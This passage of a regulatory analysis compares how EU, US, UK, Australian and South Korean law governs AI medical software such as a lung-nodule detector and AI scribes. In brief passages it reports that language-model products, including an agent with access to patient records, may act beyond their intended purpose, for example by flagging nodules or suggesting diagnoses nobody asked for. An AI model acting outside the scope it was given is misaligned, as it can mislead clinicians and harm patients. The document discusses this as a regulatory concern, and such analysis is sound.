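The company must also limit how often it uses the test set. A model with a true sensitivity of 89% has about a 13% chance of finding 543 or more of the 600 nodules by luck. If the engineers tried 20 such models and the results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 94%. Models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so the real figure would be lower, but still too high. The plan should allow one final test per retraining and keep the engineers away from the test scans.

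A fixed test set also goes out of date as hospitals buy new scanners and their patients change. The FDA wants plans to explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data. The manufacturer could add a fresh set each year and keep the old one for comparison.

These thresholds are stricter than some real ones. For another CT nodule tool, a record at Innolitics lists a target of more than 80% sensitivity with fewer than two false marks per scan. The tool reached 88.9% sensitivity, with a confidence interval from 84.9% to 93%. Only 140 of the 282 test cases had nodules, so a three-point drop would be hard to tell from chance.

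### The European counterpart

Article 43(4) of the AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider specified in advance and that were part of the initial conformity assessment are not substantial modifications. MDCG adds that they should not count as changes to the certified device under the MDR either.

A model retrained once a year does not obviously "continue to learn", since it stays the same between updates. But the definition in Article 3(23) excludes any change foreseen or planned in the initial assessment. The manufacturer can therefore argue that its annual retraining falls under this exclusion, without relying on the special provision. MDCG's statement about the MDR is less certain to help, because it covers only systems that continue to learn.

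Europe has no detailed guidance comparable to the FDA's. MDCG expects future EU guidance to build on work by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. The AI Act's mechanism will be of little use for medical devices before August 2028. Until then, the manufacturer should agree with its notified body which retraining it can do under the existing certificate. It could offer the same test set and thresholds to the FDA and the notified body, but an FDA authorisation does not bind the notified body.

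### When someone else takes on the maker's duties

A hospital or distributor can become legally responsible for a product it did not build. Article 16 of the MDR and Article 25(1) of the AI Act cover much the same conduct.

| Conduct | MDR, Article 16 | AI Act, Article 25(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the product under a new name | The seller takes on the manufacturer's duties, unless a distributor or importer agrees with the manufacturer that the label will name the manufacturer, which stays responsible | Whoever puts its name on a high-risk system becomes the provider, though a contract can allocate the duties differently |
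| Changing the intended purpose | Whoever changes it takes on the manufacturer's duties | Whoever changes it becomes the provider if the system becomes high-risk, or if it was already high-risk and the change is a substantial modification |
| Modifying the product | The same, if the change may affect compliance | The same, if the change is a substantial modification and the system remains high-risk |

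The MDR's test for modifications is easier to meet, because a change qualifies if it "may" affect compliance. If a hospital lowers the alert's threshold in a settings menu, within the range the manufacturer tested, the change should not meet the test under either law. If its data scientists retrain the alert on local scans, the change probably meets both tests.

A hospital that modifies a device only for its own patients may be able to use the in-house exemption instead. Because the original alert is on the market, the hospital would need evidence that the unmodified version does not meet those patients' needs.

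When a new provider replaces the original one under Article 25(1), the original is no longer the provider of that specific system but must help the new one. Under the European Union's July amendment, it can be fined if it doesn't. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. The maker of a general office assistant could use that exception, but it is little use to the maker of a nodule alert that is already high-risk.

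American law is less strict about rebranding. Under section 807.85 of the federal regulations, a distributor can put its own name on a device without submitting a new 510(k) if someone else has already submitted one and the distributor does not otherwise affect the device.

### Research tools that drift into patient care

A research tool can become a medical one without anyone deciding that it should. A hospital might, for example, have software that sorts archived scans for researchers. A radiologist with a difficult case asks a researcher to run one new scan through it. The radiologist finds the answer useful and asks again, and a few months later the department gets a list of suspicious scans every morning.

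By then the hospital is clearly using the software for diagnosis, so the AI Act's scientific-use exemption no longer applies. The hospital has also made a device under the MDR, so it needed either a CE mark or the documents for an in-house device before the list began. Article 16 fits this case poorly because it concerns products that were already devices.

The first request is harder to judge. A single favour is weak evidence that the hospital has adopted a new purpose for the software, but the radiologist did use unassessed software to make a decision about a patient. The simplest way to prevent the drift is to keep research output out of the clinical systems and record who opens it. The hospital also needs a written procedure for probable cancers that researchers find by chance.

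If the hospital wants the morning list, it should stop and assess the tool as a medical product. Months of informal use can't replace a study, because probably nobody recorded the software's errors.

### Use outside the stated purpose

If a radiologist uses the nodule alert on a 15-year-old when the manufacturer intends it for adults, that use does not in itself change the intended purpose under the MDR. The radiologist remains answerable under national rules on professional conduct and liability.

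However, if the hospital instructs all its radiologists to use the alert on children, it has given the product a new medical purpose and may have made an in-house device. From August 2028, the AI Act will also require deployers to take measures to ensure that they use high-risk systems according to the instructions, so routine use outside those instructions will rarely be permissible.

In the United States, practitioners may use a device outside its label, but that does not let the manufacturer promote the alert for children. Such promotion could be a major change in intended use, which requires a new 510(k).

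General-purpose assistants are harder to classify because their makers state broad purposes. Schnurr discusses a company that licenses one for all its staff, some of whom use it to summarise and compare job applications, a field in which AI can be high-risk. It is unclear whether the company has become the provider of a high-risk system. A hospital has the same problem if doctors ask an office AI assistant whether a nodule needs follow-up. A low threshold for becoming a provider would include many ordinary users, while a high one would let hospitals use unassessed software for diagnosis as long as nobody documented that purpose. The most workable test is whether the hospital organises or knowingly accepts the use as part of care.

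Even that distinction fails if an AI agent with access to patient records starts flagging nodules unprompted. Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and thinks further guidance may be necessary.

### Systems already on sale in August 2028

Under Article 111(2) of the AI Act, the high-risk rules will apply to a medical AI system released before 2 August 2028 only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. It is hard to determine what counts as a system released before then.

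In 2025, MDCG applied the unit rule, under which each product reaches the market separately. A scanner sold after the deadline, then August 2027, would have had to comply even if the company had sold identical ones for years. Recital 39 of the European Union's 2026 amendment instead applies the deadline by type and model. If the company has lawfully released at least one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling others of the same type and model without extra requirements, as long as the design stays the same.

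Suppose the company sells 20 scanners before 2 August 2028 and 300 afterwards. Applied to the new date, MDCG's approach would exempt only the first 20. Recital 39 extends the grace period to all 320. The words "type and model" appear in the recital and not in Article 111(2), and a recital cannot override an article. But the article can be read to cover all 320, and the recital is explicit enough that a court would probably follow it.

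The rule gives companies a reason to release a product just before the deadline and then leave it unchanged. Even planned retraining could end the grace period, because Article 111(2) refers to "significant changes" in design, not to substantial modifications, and has no exception for planned changes. A product in the grace period also hasn't had a conformity assessment under the AI Act, where the company could have included a change plan. If the manufacturer retrains the alert in 2029 and the change is significant, it must bring the product into full compliance, so it might keep selling a weaker model instead.

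For systems intended for public authorities, the grace period ends on 2 August 2030 even if the system does not change. It is unclear from the Act whether a public hospital counts as a public authority for this purpose. Many European hospitals are public, so a scanner manufacturer that expects to sell to them should plan for the 2030 date.

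## Where the United Kingdom, Australia and South Korea draw the line

The United Kingdom, Australia and South Korea decide whether software is a medical device mainly by its intended purpose, as the European Union and the United States do. The lung-nodule detector becomes a device in all three countries once its makers intend it to help radiologists find nodules. The countries differ more on which actions trigger legal duties. In Great Britain, giving a device away can count as placing it on the market. In Australia, the legal meaning of "supply" includes testing a device on people. South Korean law forbids anyone from using an unapproved device.

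### What makes software a device in Great Britain

The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply in England, Scotland and Wales, and still follow the EU directives that the MDR replaced. Their definition of a medical device covers software for diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease. Unlike the EU definition, it does not mention prediction or prognosis. It would still be risky to assume that the definition excludes a program that only estimates how long a cancer patient will live, because MHRA's *Guidance on Ambient Voice Technology-Enabled Products* (2026) uses both words to explain which example products have a medical purpose.

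As in the European Union, the intended purpose depends on what the manufacturer states in labels, instructions and promotion, and a general disclaimer does not outweigh medical claims made elsewhere. The MHRA also expects manufacturers to consider what a reasonable user would expect of the product based on its design and presentation.

Software that allows "direct diagnosis" is normally in Class IIa and needs certification from an approved body, the British equivalent of a notified body. Software meets this description if it provides decisive information for a diagnosis, or if its maker claims that it supports clinicians in diagnostic tasks, so the detector is probably in Class IIa. Much other software is in Class I, where the manufacturer declares conformity itself.

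### When a note-taking tool becomes a device

Many British doctors use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical record. In April 2025, NHS England advised that a scribe that used generative AI to summarise would probably be a medical device. In July 2026, the MHRA took a narrower view, saying that a scribe is not a device if it only transcribes or summarises the conversation for a clinician to check. Drafting a discharge letter from existing records, or suggesting the clinical code for a condition that someone named aloud, does not make it a device either.

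Adding an "insights" button that suggests diagnoses or treatments makes the scribe a device, even if doctors see an on-screen warning that the button does not replace traditional methods of diagnosis. A scribe that determines which follow-up tests a patient needs and orders them without human input is also a device.

Advertising alone can make the product a device, without any change to the software. In another of the agency's examples, a scribe only summarises conversations, but it has a medical purpose because its manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

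In most of the examples, the software's status as a medical device depends on whether the manufacturer intends it to add clinical conclusions that were not in the conversation or the record. Manufacturers can apply this test fairly easily, but it does not measure how dangerous the software is. A summary that omits a penicillin allergy could hurt a patient more than a poor suggestion that the doctor ignores. The MHRA leaves the safe use of scribes that are not devices largely to the organisations that adopt them.

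A scribe built on a language model may also suggest a diagnosis that nobody asked for. The agency does not treat this as a new intended purpose in itself, but it expects manufacturers to prevent such outputs through design before relying on warnings.

### What British hospitals may build and test

In Great Britain, a manufacturer's main duties begin when it places a device on the market or puts it into service. Under MHRA's *General information on the Health Institution Exemption*, any transfer to another legal entity, including a free loan or gift, counts as placing the device on the market. European law requires a commercial activity, so a hospital that gives its detector to a neighbouring hospital as a one-off favour has a better argument in France than in England that it has not placed the device on the market.

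The 2002 regulations exempt hospitals that make their own in vitro diagnostic tests, but not hospitals that make other devices, including software. The MHRA nevertheless tells hospitals to treat the exemption as covering all devices. It describes this as long-standing practice and intends to put it into law. For now, a hospital that uses its own detector relies on the regulator's policy, much as some American developers rely on the FDA's enforcement discretion. Its legal position is weaker than it would be under Article 5(5) of the EU's MDR, where the exemption is already law.

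The hospital must use the device on its own premises or in the immediate vicinity, and must not transfer it to another legal entity. These conditions are easier to apply to a physical device, such as a splint, than to software. It is unclear how they apply when a radiologist uses the software to read scans from home, whereas MDCG guidance expressly allows hospital staff in the European Union to use in-house software remotely.

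The MHRA's *Leading practice guidelines* otherwise resemble the European conditions, including the search for commercial alternatives and the public declaration. They add that the hospital should tell patients it made the device under the exemption and obtain their documented consent before using it, which the agency describes as good practice rather than a legal duty. Doing this for a detector that reads every chest CT would take much more work than anything in Article 5(5).

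The MHRA has little means of checking whether hospitals follow this advice. Its *HIE Stakeholder Survey Call for Evidence Analysis Summaries* acknowledges that hospitals do not have to register these devices, which limits what the agency knows about them.

The sponsor of a clinical investigation must notify the MHRA before the investigation starts, unless the hospital exemption applies. *Regulatory Round Up* (2026), from ABHI, the trade association for British health technology companies, gives the assessment time as 60 days. The MHRA also asks hospitals to tell it about exempt studies, but cannot require them to. The hospital in the example already plans to license its detector, so it should not treat the live test on 500 patients as exempt.

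The silent trial is harder to classify, as it is in the European Union. In *HRA welcomes new recommendations on AI regulation in healthcare* (2026), the Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England, called for more clarity about when work on AI counts as research. The hospital should ask both regulators before it enrols 3,000 patients.

### Northern Ireland

The EU's MDR applies in Northern Ireland under the Windsor Framework, the region's post-Brexit trade arrangement. A hospital in Belfast that builds its own detector must therefore meet Article 5(5), and MHRA refers it to MDCG's guidance. A hospital in Glasgow follows the British policy instead.

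The difference also affects AI scribes. Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology* notes that the MHRA interpreted only the law of Great Britain, and suggests that this may reflect uncertainty about how the European Union will treat such products. A scribe that falls outside device law in Great Britain may therefore still fall under it in Northern Ireland.

### The AI Airlock and the National Commission

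The AI Airlock is the MHRA's regulatory sandbox for medical AI. Developers bring products that don't fit the current rules well and work with the agency and outside experts to identify the difficulties. Some products go through tests in several settings, while others go through only simulation workshops. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), the second phase attracted 51 applications and took seven candidates between April 2025 and March 2026. One was TORTUS, an AI scribe that the programme used to study when documentation starts to influence clinical decisions.

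The Airlock found that products built on language models may start performing functions outside their intended purpose without active safeguards. It also found that people may check a system less carefully as they get used to it being right. A six-week study may therefore overestimate how well radiologists will catch the nodule detector's mistakes after two years.

The programme mainly produces evidence for future guidance, whereas a sandbox under the EU's AI Act also gives developers some protection from fines.

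In September 2025, the MHRA set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. It reported a year later, after hearing from more than 12,000 people. The Commission's best-known proposal would let a new model into use early, under close supervision, and grant fuller authorisation only after the model had performed well on real patients. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. The Commission also wants continuous monitoring of AI devices, public access to safety information about them and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

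The UK government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that draft guidance on changes to AI devices is due by December 2026 and a full timetable by spring 2027. The 2002 regulations still govern the detector, because accepting a recommendation does not change the law.

Staged authorisation could give patients useful tools sooner, and real use reveals faults that a small study misses, but only if hospitals notice them. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, said that the real test was whether the NHS had the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale now needed. If it does not, staged authorisation would release tools early without the promised supervision.

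HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* also reports the Commission's concern that the makers of many AI products put them in Class I themselves, which leaves regulators with a limited understanding of the risks. Yet the regulations the government had already drafted in May 2026 would generally keep software in Class I, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026). The draft would also let an approved body agree to a manufacturer's planned software changes in advance. The government expected to adopt it in December 2026 and bring it into force in June 2027, subject to Parliament. The classification rules may need another revision soon afterwards.

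### Australia

Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) uses intended purpose to decide whether software is a medical device. A ministerial determination, one of two ways Australia removes software from regulation, excludes certain products altogether, including many wellness apps and programs that only store or transmit patients' records. The minister can change this list without amending the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989, so developers should check the current version.

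Australia exempts clinical decision support software from entry in the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods if it only supports a health professional's decisions, does not replace the professional's judgement, and does not directly process medical images or signals from other devices. The detector does not qualify because it processes images, which also excludes it from the similar American exception. Unlike in the United States, exempt software is still a device in Australia, so its maker must meet the basic safety and performance requirements and report serious problems.

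A device normally has to be in the register before anyone supplies it. Under the Act, supply includes giving or lending a product, testing its safety or efficacy in people, and using it to treat someone. The EU's MDR, by contrast, excludes devices under clinical investigation from its definitions of release.

Since testing counts as supply, a study of an unregistered device needs its own permission. Australia has two schemes for this:

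- Under the **Clinical Trial Notification** scheme, an ethics committee reviews the study and the sponsor notifies the TGA before it begins. The agency does not evaluate the device first.
- Under the **Clinical Trial Approval** scheme, the TGA reviews the device as well. Sponsors mostly use this for novel or high-risk products.

The live test on 500 patients would suit the notification scheme, which is less demanding than a European application for a clinical investigation. The regulator still learns that the study exists, which might not happen with an American nonsignificant-risk study. For the silent trial, the hospital could argue that it is testing the software on scans rather than "in persons", but submitting a notification would be an easy way to avoid depending on that argument.

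Australian laboratories have a special route for tests they develop themselves, but Australia has no general exemption like Article 5(5) for hospital software. A hospital could argue that it is not supplying a detector that it uses only in-house. That argument is weak if using software to diagnose a patient is part of the patient's treatment, as most patients would assume. The hospital should get the TGA's view before its radiologists start using the detector routinely.

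### South Korea

South Korea has a separate law for digital medicine, the Digital Medical Products Act, in force since January 2025. It covers devices that use digital technology, including AI, to diagnose or treat disease, predict a patient's response to treatment or monitor its effects. The older Medical Devices Act applies where the new one has no provision. The new law also creates a category for digital products that support health but are not medical devices, such as some wearables. Makers can seek certification of how well these products perform. Neither the EU nor the US has an equivalent category for products in the disputed area between fitness trackers and blood pressure monitors.

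The Ministry of Food and Drug Safety regulates both kinds of product. How much review a medical device needs depends on its class, from 1 to 4. The Medical Devices Act prohibits selling, lending, giving away or using a device that lacks the required approval, certification or notification. It also prohibits making one for those purposes.

The word "using" matters most to the university hospital, which cannot avoid regulation by arguing, as an American hospital might, that it has not distributed anything. There is also no broad exemption for software that a hospital builds for its own patients, so routine use in the radiology department would need the same kind of authorisation as a commercial launch. This protects patients from badly tested local tools, but a hospital with an unusual patient population may have to wait until a company is interested in supplying one.

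A clinical trial of an unapproved device normally needs approval from both the ministry, which reviews the trial plan, and a review board. For some low-risk trials of digital devices, the board's approval is enough. The silent trial is a good candidate for this exemption. The live test might also qualify if radiologists first read each scan without the AI tool.

The AI Basic Act, a general law on AI, followed in January 2026. Its "high-impact" category includes AI in medical devices that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights. Companies responsible for such AI must manage its risks, explain its results as far as technically possible, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records. The law does not create a second approval procedure, so the ministry still decides whether the detector can go on sale.

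South Korea also anticipated the complaint about double regulation that European device makers are still making. Under its AI Basic Act, equivalent measures that a company has taken under another law can count as fulfilling the corresponding duties, to the extent that the implementing decree provides. This is simpler for manufacturers, but it protects patients equally well only if device reviewers examine matters such as explanation and oversight. The government said it would delay fines for at least the first year, so there is little enforcement from which to judge the law.

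### The five stages compared

| Stage | Great Britain | Australia | South Korea | Main difference from the EU or US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 40,000 archived scans | Research and data law, but no device approval | Same | Same | None of substance |
| Silent trial on 3,000 patients | Ethics review; notification to the MHRA unclear | Ethics review; notification to the TGA advisable | Review board, possibly also the ministry | The US has a clearer route, as an exempt diagnostic study |
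| Live test on 500 patients | Notification to the MHRA and a 60-day assessment | Ethics approval and notification to the TGA | Ministry and review board, or the board alone if the risk is low | Australia's regulator does less than the EU's, but hears of studies that the FDA may not |
| Routine use in the hospital | Allowed by MHRA policy, on conditions | Probably needs entry in the register | Needs authorisation | The EU has a statutory exemption; the US position is uncertain |
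| Sale inside a scanner | UKCA or CE mark, and registration | Entry in the register | Authorisation, plus duties under the AI Basic Act | Only South Korea and the EU add a general AI law |

The scanner manufacturer may be able to use approval from one country to enter another. Great Britain still accepts CE-marked devices, which make up about 90% of those in use there, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments*. The government has consulted on accepting them indefinitely. The draft regulations would add a route for qualifying devices authorised in Australia, Canada or the United States, but not South Korea. Latham & Watkins expect this route to open in 2028. An approved body would first have to issue a certificate for all but the lowest-risk eligible devices.

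An FDA clearance could then help the nodule alert reach British hospitals, but a hospital whose scanners differ from those used in the American tests would still have good reason to run its own silent trial first.
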